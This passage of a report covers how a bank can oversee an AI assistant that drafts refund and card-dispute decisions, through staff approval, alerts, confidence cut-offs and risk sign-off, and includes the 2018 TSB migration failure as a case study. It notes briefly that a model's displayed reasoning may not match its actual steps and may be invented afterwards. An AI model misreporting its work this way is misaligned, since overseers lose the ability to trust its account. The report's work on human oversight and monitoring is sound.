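*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. The company randomly assigned 647 customer service workers either to handle all their chats or to supervise an AI agent on the simpler ones. Software also monitored the agent and alerted the worker to problems. On the simpler chats, the average length fell by 16.8% and customers were no more likely to make contact again about the same problem, but ratings fell by 0.41 points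 out of 5.

The results depended on how the person became involved. The table compares the chats the agent handled with similar ones that people handled alone.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | 65% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Software reported a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
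| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Software reported a frustrated customer | 9% | 41% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |

Workers did well when an alert pointed them to a specific problem early in the chat. Alerts about frustration tended to come late, and workers then replied more slowly and wrote less. So a bank should base its alerts on signs of a wrong answer that appear before the customer gets angry.

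The study is a limited guide to refunds. Customers rated only 17% of chats, and a customer who wrongly receives £50 may still give five stars. Wang and colleagues compared people monitoring an AI with people doing the work themselves, not with people approving an AI's drafts. The agent also dates from 2024, and newer ones may need people to step in less often.

At the example bank, monitoring is not an adequate replacement for staff approval because too many of the assistant's drafts are wrong. If only 0.2% were wrong, 40 customers a week would get a wrong outcome without approval, and the case for monitoring would be strong, provided the bank could quickly stop a repeating fault.

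### Approving only some cases

The bank could send only some requests to staff for approval, using triggers like those the FSB recommends to select them. The table shows what might happen to the 200 wrong drafts in a week.

| What staff approve | Requests | Wrong drafts among them | Wrong outcomes if staff catch 50% | If they catch 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20,000 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
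| Requests above £40 | 3,000 | 40 | 180 | 170 |
| Refusals | 8,000 | 80 | 160 | 140 |
| Cases where the assistant is uncertain | 6,000 | 160 | 120 | 80 |
| Customers known to be vulnerable | 1,000 | 40 | 180 | 170 |
| A random tenth | 2,000 | 20 | 190 | 185 |

At the present catch rate, none of the partial designs meets the tolerance of 100. But if staff reviewed only the 6,000 uncertain cases, the 500 hours they now spend would give them 5 minutes for each. If that raised the catch rate to 75%, fewer wrong outcomes would reach customers than under full approval today. The catch rate must be at least 62.5% for this to work, and the bank can test whether staff reach it by planting errors before it changes anything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly found, in a model of fatigue with no human reviewers, that sending a tiring reviewer every action from a coding agent can be less safe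 than sending fewer.

One option is to end staff approval for refund requests below a set amount. This limit is easy to explain, and it caps the loss on any single refund made without approval. It should apply to the amount the customer asks for. If it applied to the amount paid, staff would never see a refusal, because a refusal pays nothing. Customers may learn the limit and ask for just under it.

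Requiring staff approval for decisions about vulnerable customers protects the people a mistake would hurt most, but the bank does not know who many of them are. Having staff check every refusal would protect some of those it has not identified, because a wrong refusal harms someone who is short of money.

The bank should always keep some random approval, even though it prevents few errors. It is the only design in the table that shows how often the assistant is wrong in the cases the other rules let through, and it keeps staff in practice for when the assistant has to stop. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a comparable choice for food-aid payments in the US. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could have detected, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Combining this with ordinary review brought 25 to their target,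 because reviewers could also find errors the AI had missed.

### Choosing a confidence cut-off

To send uncertain cases to staff, the bank needs a score for each draft and a cut-off below which a person must approve it. The simplest score is the model's stated confidence. The bank collects drafts with their scores, has specialists decide the same cases without seeing the drafts, and counts the drafts' errors at each score level.

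| Stated confidence | Requests a week | Wrong drafts | Error rate at this level and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 8,000 | 12 | 0.15% |
| 95% to 99% | 6,000 | 28 | 0.29% |
| 90% to 95% | 4,000 | 60 | 0.56% |
| Below 90% | 2,000 | 100 | 1% |

If the bank set the cut-off at 90%, the requests that skipped approval would have an error rate of 0.56%, which is above the tolerance. At 95%, the rate would be 0.29%. The 14,000 requests above that cut-off would produce 40 wrong outcomes a week, so staff could miss 60 of the 160 wrong drafts below it without the bank exceeding its tolerance.

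The bank shouldn't treat its approvers' past decisions as the right answers. Approvers miss half the errors, so the error rate for cases above 90% would appear to be 0.28%, and the bank would choose a cut-off that lets too many errors through. To have an 80% chance of showing that a group with a true error rate of 0.29% is below 0.5%, the bank would need specialists to decide about 5,300 cases, which would take 530 hours at 6 minutes each. Those should be new cases, not the ones the bank used to choose the cut-off.

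A model's stated confidence needs this check because the model produces the number in the same way as the rest of its text, so a model that states 95% confidence may not be right 95 times in 100. The percentages in the table are too low, since drafts with a stated confidence of 90% to 95% were right 98.5% of the time. This is harmless because the bank only needs the drafts to be ranked correctly, with most of the errors among those with the lowest stated confidence. A model that stated 99% confidence in good and bad drafts alike would be useless for this purpose, no matter how accurate it was overall.

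Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of staff approval. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A bank comparing suppliers should ask how much review each system needs to reach a given reliability, as well as how accurate it is.

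A confidence cut-off won't catch errors that the model scores as high confidence. An assistant working from last year's fee document will apply the old rule with high confidence, and those refunds will skip approval. The bank's best chance of finding them is the random share of refunds that staff review, provided those staff have the current rule. The bank also has to recheck the cut-off whenever the supplier updates the model, because the confidence scores may shift even when accuracy doesn't.

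## Approving the remaining risk

A bank can use trials and planted errors to measure how often its assistant is wrong and how many of its mistakes staff catch, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining errors are acceptable. After a trial that found 6 errors in 1,500 cases, the example bank must decide whether to let its assistant work on 500 card disputes a week.

### Who decides and who can refuse

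Most banks divide this work among "three lines of defence". The business proposes the expansion and shows that it is safe enough. Independent risk and compliance staff challenge the proposal, and internal audit checks that the whole process works. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB, applies this to AI. The business would set out the use, its benefits, the controls and the remaining risk. The risk staff would then check whether the risk rating, test plan and limits are sound.

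The board doesn't have to approve every stage, but it must set the firm's risk appetite, which is the amount of risk the firm is willing to take. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC doesn't ask for a separate risk appetite for AI. Whether or not a bank sets one, the board has to express its risk appetite as a number that other people can use. For instance, the example bank's board might let the accountable owner accept a worst plausible loss of up to £10,000 a week on card disputes (an invented limit) and send anything larger to its risk committee.

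The owner makes the decision, but she gains if the assistant cuts her costs, so other people need the power to stop her. Compliance staff should have a veto over anything that would break the law, and nobody in the business should be able to overrule it. Risk staff should be able to block a proposal when the evidence doesn't support it. The owner could appeal to the risk committee, which would answer in writing. Internal audit shouldn't have a veto, because it would later have to audit its own decision.

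A veto can make a risk manager too cautious, because she may get the blame for a bad launch but won't get it for preventing a good one. Anyone who uses a veto should therefore state what evidence would persuade them to lift it.

### Calculating what remains

The owner needs two figures, one for an ordinary week and one for a bad fault:

expected harm per week = disputes per week × error rate × harm per error

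harm from a fault = disputes per week × error rate during the fault × harm per error × weeks to stop.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose each wrong outcome costs a customer £120, made up of a disputed payment at the £100 cap and £20 in further costs such as a late fee.

| Case | Error rate | How long | Customers harmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate from the trial | 0.4% | Each week | 2 | £240 |
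| Upper bound from the trial | 0.79% | Each week | About 4 | About £475 |
| A serious fault | 10% | One week | 50 | £6,000 |
| The same fault, stopped twice as fast | 10% | Half a week | 25 | £3,000 |

The 10% error rate is a judgment, and the owner should ask where it came from. In the trial, disputes about cancelled subscriptions made up a tenth of the cases, so a fault that made the system decide all of them wrongly could produce an error rate of about 10%. If every decision were wrong, 500 customers would lose £60,000 in a week. Staff who approve each decision would probably notice that, but the owner should see the figure and the reason for treating it as implausible.

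The one-week duration also needs to be justified. If specialists check 100 of the 500 disputes each week and the bank halts the assistant at 3 errors, an error rate of 10% would almost certainly trigger a halt at the next check. If the true error rate were 0.4%, a false stop would occur about once in 126 weeks. Checking 50 disputes twice a week takes the same staff time and halves the delay. Halting at 2 errors would then give each check a 96% chance of catching the 10% error rate, but false stops would occur about once in 29 weeks. Since a false stop only returns 500 disputes to people who already know how to decide them, the more frequent checks seem worth the extra false stops.

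These sums assume that staff catch none of the assistant's mistakes. They will catch some, but the bank hasn't measured how many they catch in disputes, so it shouldn't count on those catches yet.

The owner also needs to know how often staff are wrong today. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, a sponsored article on Risk.net, reports that some participants at an industry roundtable in June 2026 questioned the premise that AI only adds risk, since it may reduce existing human error. The owner can use the trial to compare error rates because staff decided the same 1,500 disputes. If specialists found that staff had got 15 wrong (again an invented figure), refusing the assistant would leave about 5 customers in every 500 with a wrong outcome, compared with 2 if the assistant were used. However, a fault in the assistant can affect 50 people in the same way, while staff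 errors tend to be scattered.

### Harm that a total can hide

The number of people who may suffer severe harm should appear on its own line, separate from the total loss of £475 a week, which is small for a bank. The bank should also explain how it would find and help them. If one wrong outcome in 50 left a customer unable to pay the rent or buy food, that would happen to between 2 and 4 people a year. Valuing each case at £500 would add less than £40 a week to the total, so an owner who saw only the total could easily miss these cases.

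The owner shouldn't subtract the bank's savings from the harm either, because customers bear the harm. If the assistant's drafts save staff ten minutes per dispute, the bank saves about £1,670 a week at £20 an hour, far more than £475. That saving is a reason to want the expansion, and it could pay for a faster check or more specialists.

The owner has no authority to accept some harms, whatever the benefit. Crowell & Moring note that using AI doesn't change a bank's existing legal obligations or the standards for judging whether it has broken them. For example, the owner can't approve a design that would hold refunds of unauthorised payments past the next-working-day deadline, however small the sums. The owner also can't approve an assistant that refuses more disputes from customers of one ethnic group because of their ethnicity.

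The owner can still accept occasional mistakes, provided the bank finds and corrects them, because no bank can promise that its staff or software will never make one. But the 0.5% tolerance is an internal limit and gives the bank no defence against a customer's claim.

### Approve, cap, defer or refuse

The trial ruled out full approval, which would give the assistant all 2,000 disputes a week.

Approval with a cap suits a case like this one, where the likely harm is modest and more experience would help. It can also become a lazy compromise. If the assistant sometimes discloses other customers' data, a cap of 500 only makes the disclosures less frequent. The owner should use a cap when she could defend the harm that might still occur under it, and never to avoid refusing approval.

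Deferring makes sense when the bank can say what evidence is missing and when it will be available. The example bank could run a new trial of 2,370 disputes, which would take about nine and a half weeks at 250 a week. But an assistant that is wrong 0.4% of the time would usually fail again, so the bank would do better to improve the assistant first. A deferral without a date or a list of missing evidence is in effect a refusal, and the project team has to guess what the bank needs.

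The owner should refuse approval when the law forbids the design, when nobody can stop the system in time, or when the worst plausible harm is too large even at the smallest useful cap. A refusal applies to the version she reviewed, so the team can return with a different one.

### What the decision record contains

The record lets someone who wasn't in the room see what the owner knew and what she agreed to. For the capped stage, it might look like this (all the entries are invented):

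| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve with a cap; the owner's name and the date |
| Exact use and limits | 500 card disputes a week, up to £100 each, excluding cancelled subscriptions. Staff consult the drafts for four weeks, then approve each decision |
| Evidence | 6 errors in 1,500 disputes: 0.4%, with an upper bound of 0.79% |
| Gaps in the evidence | No customer has answered the assistant's questions. The trial had too few vulnerable customers to judge results for them. Nobody has measured how many wrong drafts staff catch |
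| Expected harm | 2 customers and £240 a week; about 4 and £475 at the upper bound |
| Worst plausible harm | 50 customers and £6,000, if a 10% fault runs for a week |
| Severe harm | 2 to 4 customers a year unable to pay for essentials |
| Stop criteria | 3 errors in the weekly check of 100, or one disclosure of another customer's data |
| Test results | The stop worked in the test copy. The last live drill, on refunds, failed because the fallback turned customers away |
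| Dissent | The head of disputes would defer until customers have tried the assistant's questions |
| Conditions | Nine people stay trained to decide disputes from scratch. A fallback drill succeeds before staff start approving drafts |
| Expiry | 12 weeks after the start |
| Events that void the approval | A change to the model, instructions, tools, data or supplier; a new type of dispute; a change in the dispute rules; fewer than nine trained staff |

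The figures cover all 1,500 disputes in the trial, including the subscription disputes that the capped stage leaves out, because the team decided to leave those out only after seeing the errors.

The entry for dissent should include the owner's answer. Here she might write that staff will ask customers the questions at this stage and can explain any that are confusing. If the head of disputes turns out to be right, the bank will know whose warning to look at again.

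When the approval expires, the system should withdraw the assistant's access to disputes unless the owner has renewed it. If the expiry date is only a reminder, a busy owner may ignore it, and the assistant will keep its access without approval.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company recommends relying on records of what an agent did, such as its tool requests and their results, rather than on the reasoning the model displays, because that reasoning may not match the steps the model took. Even when a decision is correct, the explanation an owner reads could be one the model made up afterwards. Like Hsu and colleagues, the company would accept partial retesting after a change if the bank can show which parts the change did not affect.

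### How TSB decided to go live

In April 2018, the UK bank TSB moved its customers, about 5.2 million people, to a new computer platform. The move didn't involve AI, but regulators have published an unusually detailed account of how the bank approved a change that would affect customers immediately.

TSB had been renting its systems from its former parent, Lloyds Banking Group. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's own platform, which a Sabadell subsidiary called SABIS would build and run. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks. According to its *Final Notice* (2022), TSB missed its first target for the move, November 2017, and announced a new target of early 2018 almost a month before its board approved the new plan.

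#### What the board heard

On 10 April 2018, TSB's board learned that none of the bank's business heads had completed the written statements that their areas were ready. The board didn't challenge this. Three days later, the Prudential Regulation Authority told TSB that if it went ahead, it should set out clearly which risks it had accepted and why.

On 18 April, the board considered a 972-page memo that recommended going ahead with the migration. Eight essential functions, including parts of fraud operations and card services, still had to pass their tests or get a workaround. Four of the twelve statements were still missing. The risk team supported going ahead but noted that its coverage of some testing was limited, and the board doesn't appear to have discussed what that meant. The board authorised a sub-committee to start the migration that weekend, provided TSB resolved the open issues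 or found alternatives.

#### What TSB didn't test

TSB had two data centres that would share the work, and it had planned to test them together under heavy load. The joint test would have interrupted services already running on the new platform, such as cash machines, for three to four hours. TSB therefore accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one centre, on the reasoning that if one could carry the load, two would do so easily.

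The fault lay in how the centres shared the work. A customer might log in through one centre and have her next request go to the other, which had no session for her and returned an error. Testing a single centre could not have revealed this. TSB's IT staff regarded the choice to test only one as purely technical, so they didn't document it or take it to the committee responsible for such decisions. The final test report mentioned that only one centre had been tested, but gave this as a reason to expect better performance in live use.

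#### What followed

TSB went live on 22 April with no way to return to the Lloyds platform. Many customers couldn't log in, so they phoned or went to branches, but the phone lines and branches couldn't cope. BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* reports that up to 1.9 million customers couldn't bank online, some for weeks. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) records 225,492 complaints and £32.7 million in redress by April 2019. TSB didn't return to normal until 10 December 2018.

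In November 2019, TSB published a review it had commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May. Williams (2019), in *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown*, reported that the review criticised both the board and the technology chief, and that TSB's chairman said the board disagreed with some of the findings. A member of the board at the time blamed SABIS. In Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019), he said that if the findings were right, he and the rest of the board had never heard about the decision to test one centre. The regulators later established that TSB's own IT function had agreed to that decision, so the information had reached the bank but not its board.

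In December 2022, the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9 million. Without a 30% discount for settling, the fines would have totalled £69.5 million, according to the Bank of England.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) records a separate £81,620 fine for Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer. SABIS had sent TSB a letter saying it was confident that the platform was ready. Parts of the letter, and of the suppliers' confirmations behind it, described expectations rather than finished work. Abarca assured the board it could rely on SABIS's confirmation, but he didn't explain why, and the letter wasn't in the board's papers. The example bank would repeat this mistake if its record cited a supplier's promise that an update "will be fully tested" instead of the test results.

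### One owner or several?

TSB's risk register listed Abarca as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause instability and poor outcomes for customers, but both still occurred.

Supporters of a single owner, such as Duffus and May, answer that decisions stall when authority is shared. They also concede that a named owner has no real authority over a supplier's system if the contract never granted it. Participants at the Risk.net roundtable, which Cisco helped convene, went further and argued that forcing accountability onto one owner often places it on the people least able to control the outcome. A process that uses fraud signals, product information and customer messages can fail between departments, where no single executive is in charge. The participants are anonymous and *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure* does not report how many agreed, but the argument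 can be judged without that information.

Much of what happened at TSB supports it. The Financial Conduct Authority found that SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers. Sabadell announced the April date to investors, and TSB's board didn't press the executives hard enough. The Prudential Regulation Authority itself concluded that a bank shouldn't rely on one person for the expertise to manage such risks.

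But Abarca did have some power. He had been instrumental in postponing the original date in 2017, and he could have investigated SABIS's claims before vouching for them. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, notes that the findings concerned his own assurance to the board, and left open whether senior managers might be held responsible for failings by the people below them. The bank was also held responsible, and its fines were nearly 600 times his.

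It seems best for one person to own the decision and several others to vouch for the facts. At the example bank, the head of disputes would sign for the trial results, the technical lead for the stop tests, and the supplier manager for the contract. The owner would sign only for accepting the risk on that evidence. If the supplier changes the model overnight, she should be accountable for whether the bank had a way to notice, but not for the change itself.

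The head of customer service must also have the authority to refuse the launch or halt the assistant herself. If she would have to phone her manager first, the manager is the real owner and should sign instead.

### Routine signatures and fixed dates

TSB's memo was dated four days before the board met and would have taken more than 32 hours to read at two minutes a page. The business heads' statements were identical, except that the one from IT had an extra paragraph about SABIS. The heads may still have checked, but the reader can't tell which of them did. A bank can make such statements harder to copy by asking each person to write a few sentences about what evidence they examined and which part of it they trust least.

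Internal audit could also test the approvers, much as the bank tests staff with planted errors. Once a year, it might submit a proposal with a serious flaw, such as a stop criterion that nobody measures, and withdraw the proposal if the owner approves it.

A deadline can undermine even careful people. In January 2018, TSB learned that it had to migrate by June to keep its method of calculating how much capital it needed. Sabadell then made its announcement to investors. About two weeks before the migration, TSB's executives asked the risk team to wind up its oversight, partly to avoid distracting people from preparing. TSB had a back-up date in May, and regulators acknowledge that it always intended to wait until it was ready. By April, though, a delay would have publicly disappointed many people.

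The example bank can avoid some of this by waiting until the owner has signed before it announces the launch date or moves dispute staff to other jobs. The owner's bonus shouldn't depend on the launch. Risk staff should stay involved through the first weeks of live use, when the project team will be busiest and least likely to welcome them.

### Small approvals that add up

To meet the April date, TSB departed from three of the 15 principles it had written to keep the revised plan safe. For instance, it skipped a separate phase for repeating earlier tests after code changes, although it did some of that testing alongside other work. TSB had a reason for each departure, but the Prudential Regulation Authority criticised it for failing to assess what the departures meant for the risk of the whole programme.

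The same thing can happen to a cap. Suppose the example bank treats any increase of up to 20% as minor and lets the project team approve it. The first increase takes the assistant from 500 disputes a week to 600 and adds less than one wrong outcome a week, even at the upper bound. After eight such increases, the cap would be about 2,150 a week, which is more disputes than the bank receives. The team would have reached the full use that the trial ruled out without anyone having decided to allow it.

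The bank can prevent this by measuring every increase against the last full approval. The board's £10,000 limit also helps if staff recalculate the worst plausible loss at each increase. A 10% fault lasting a week costs £12 for each dispute in the weekly cap, so the third increase, to 864 disputes, would take that loss to about £10,400. The decision would then pass to the risk committee.

Losses from separate workflows can add up in the same way. If five workflows each have a worst plausible loss of £6,000 and all use the same model, one bad update could cost £30,000 in a week, although no single owner accepted more than £6,000. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company suggests that institutions track how many business lines share a model or data source, and how long they would need to detect and contain errors from it. Someone above the individual owners has to review the total,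 and the risk committee is the obvious choice.

### Paying for an outside opinion

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also recommends outside assessment when a bank lacks the skill, independence or access to judge a system itself. Its response describes a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, and matches the controls to clauses in the company's own standard, AIUC-1. The company would benefit if more banks bought assessments, but it says that regulators needn't prescribe a particular certification and that the institution, not the assessor, should decide whether the risk is acceptable.

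The proposal is strongest where a bank can't check the evidence itself. A supplier may refuse to show its test records to 50 banks but agree to show them to one assessor acting for all 50. A small lender may also have nobody qualified to judge a statistical trial who didn't help run it. The example bank would still learn little about how its system handles disputes from an assessment of the supplier's model alone, because the bank adds its own instructions, data and tools.

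A general requirement to buy such assessments would be harder to justify. It would conflict with GFMA's request that the FSB's practices not become prescriptive, though the large banks GFMA represents have an interest in avoiding the cost. An assessor that depends on repeat business also has a reason not to fail its clients. The bank can reduce that problem by having internal audit or the risk committee choose the assessor, instead of the project team.

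TSB's case shows how an outside review can become outdated. An external consultant had reviewed the framework of questions and evidence behind the business heads' statements. In February 2018, after that review, TSB made its IT function responsible for confirming which performance tests had taken place. The 972-page memo still cited the consultant's work, and nobody appears to have told the board explicitly about the change. If an event causes an approval to lapse, any outside report the approval relies on should therefore lapse too.
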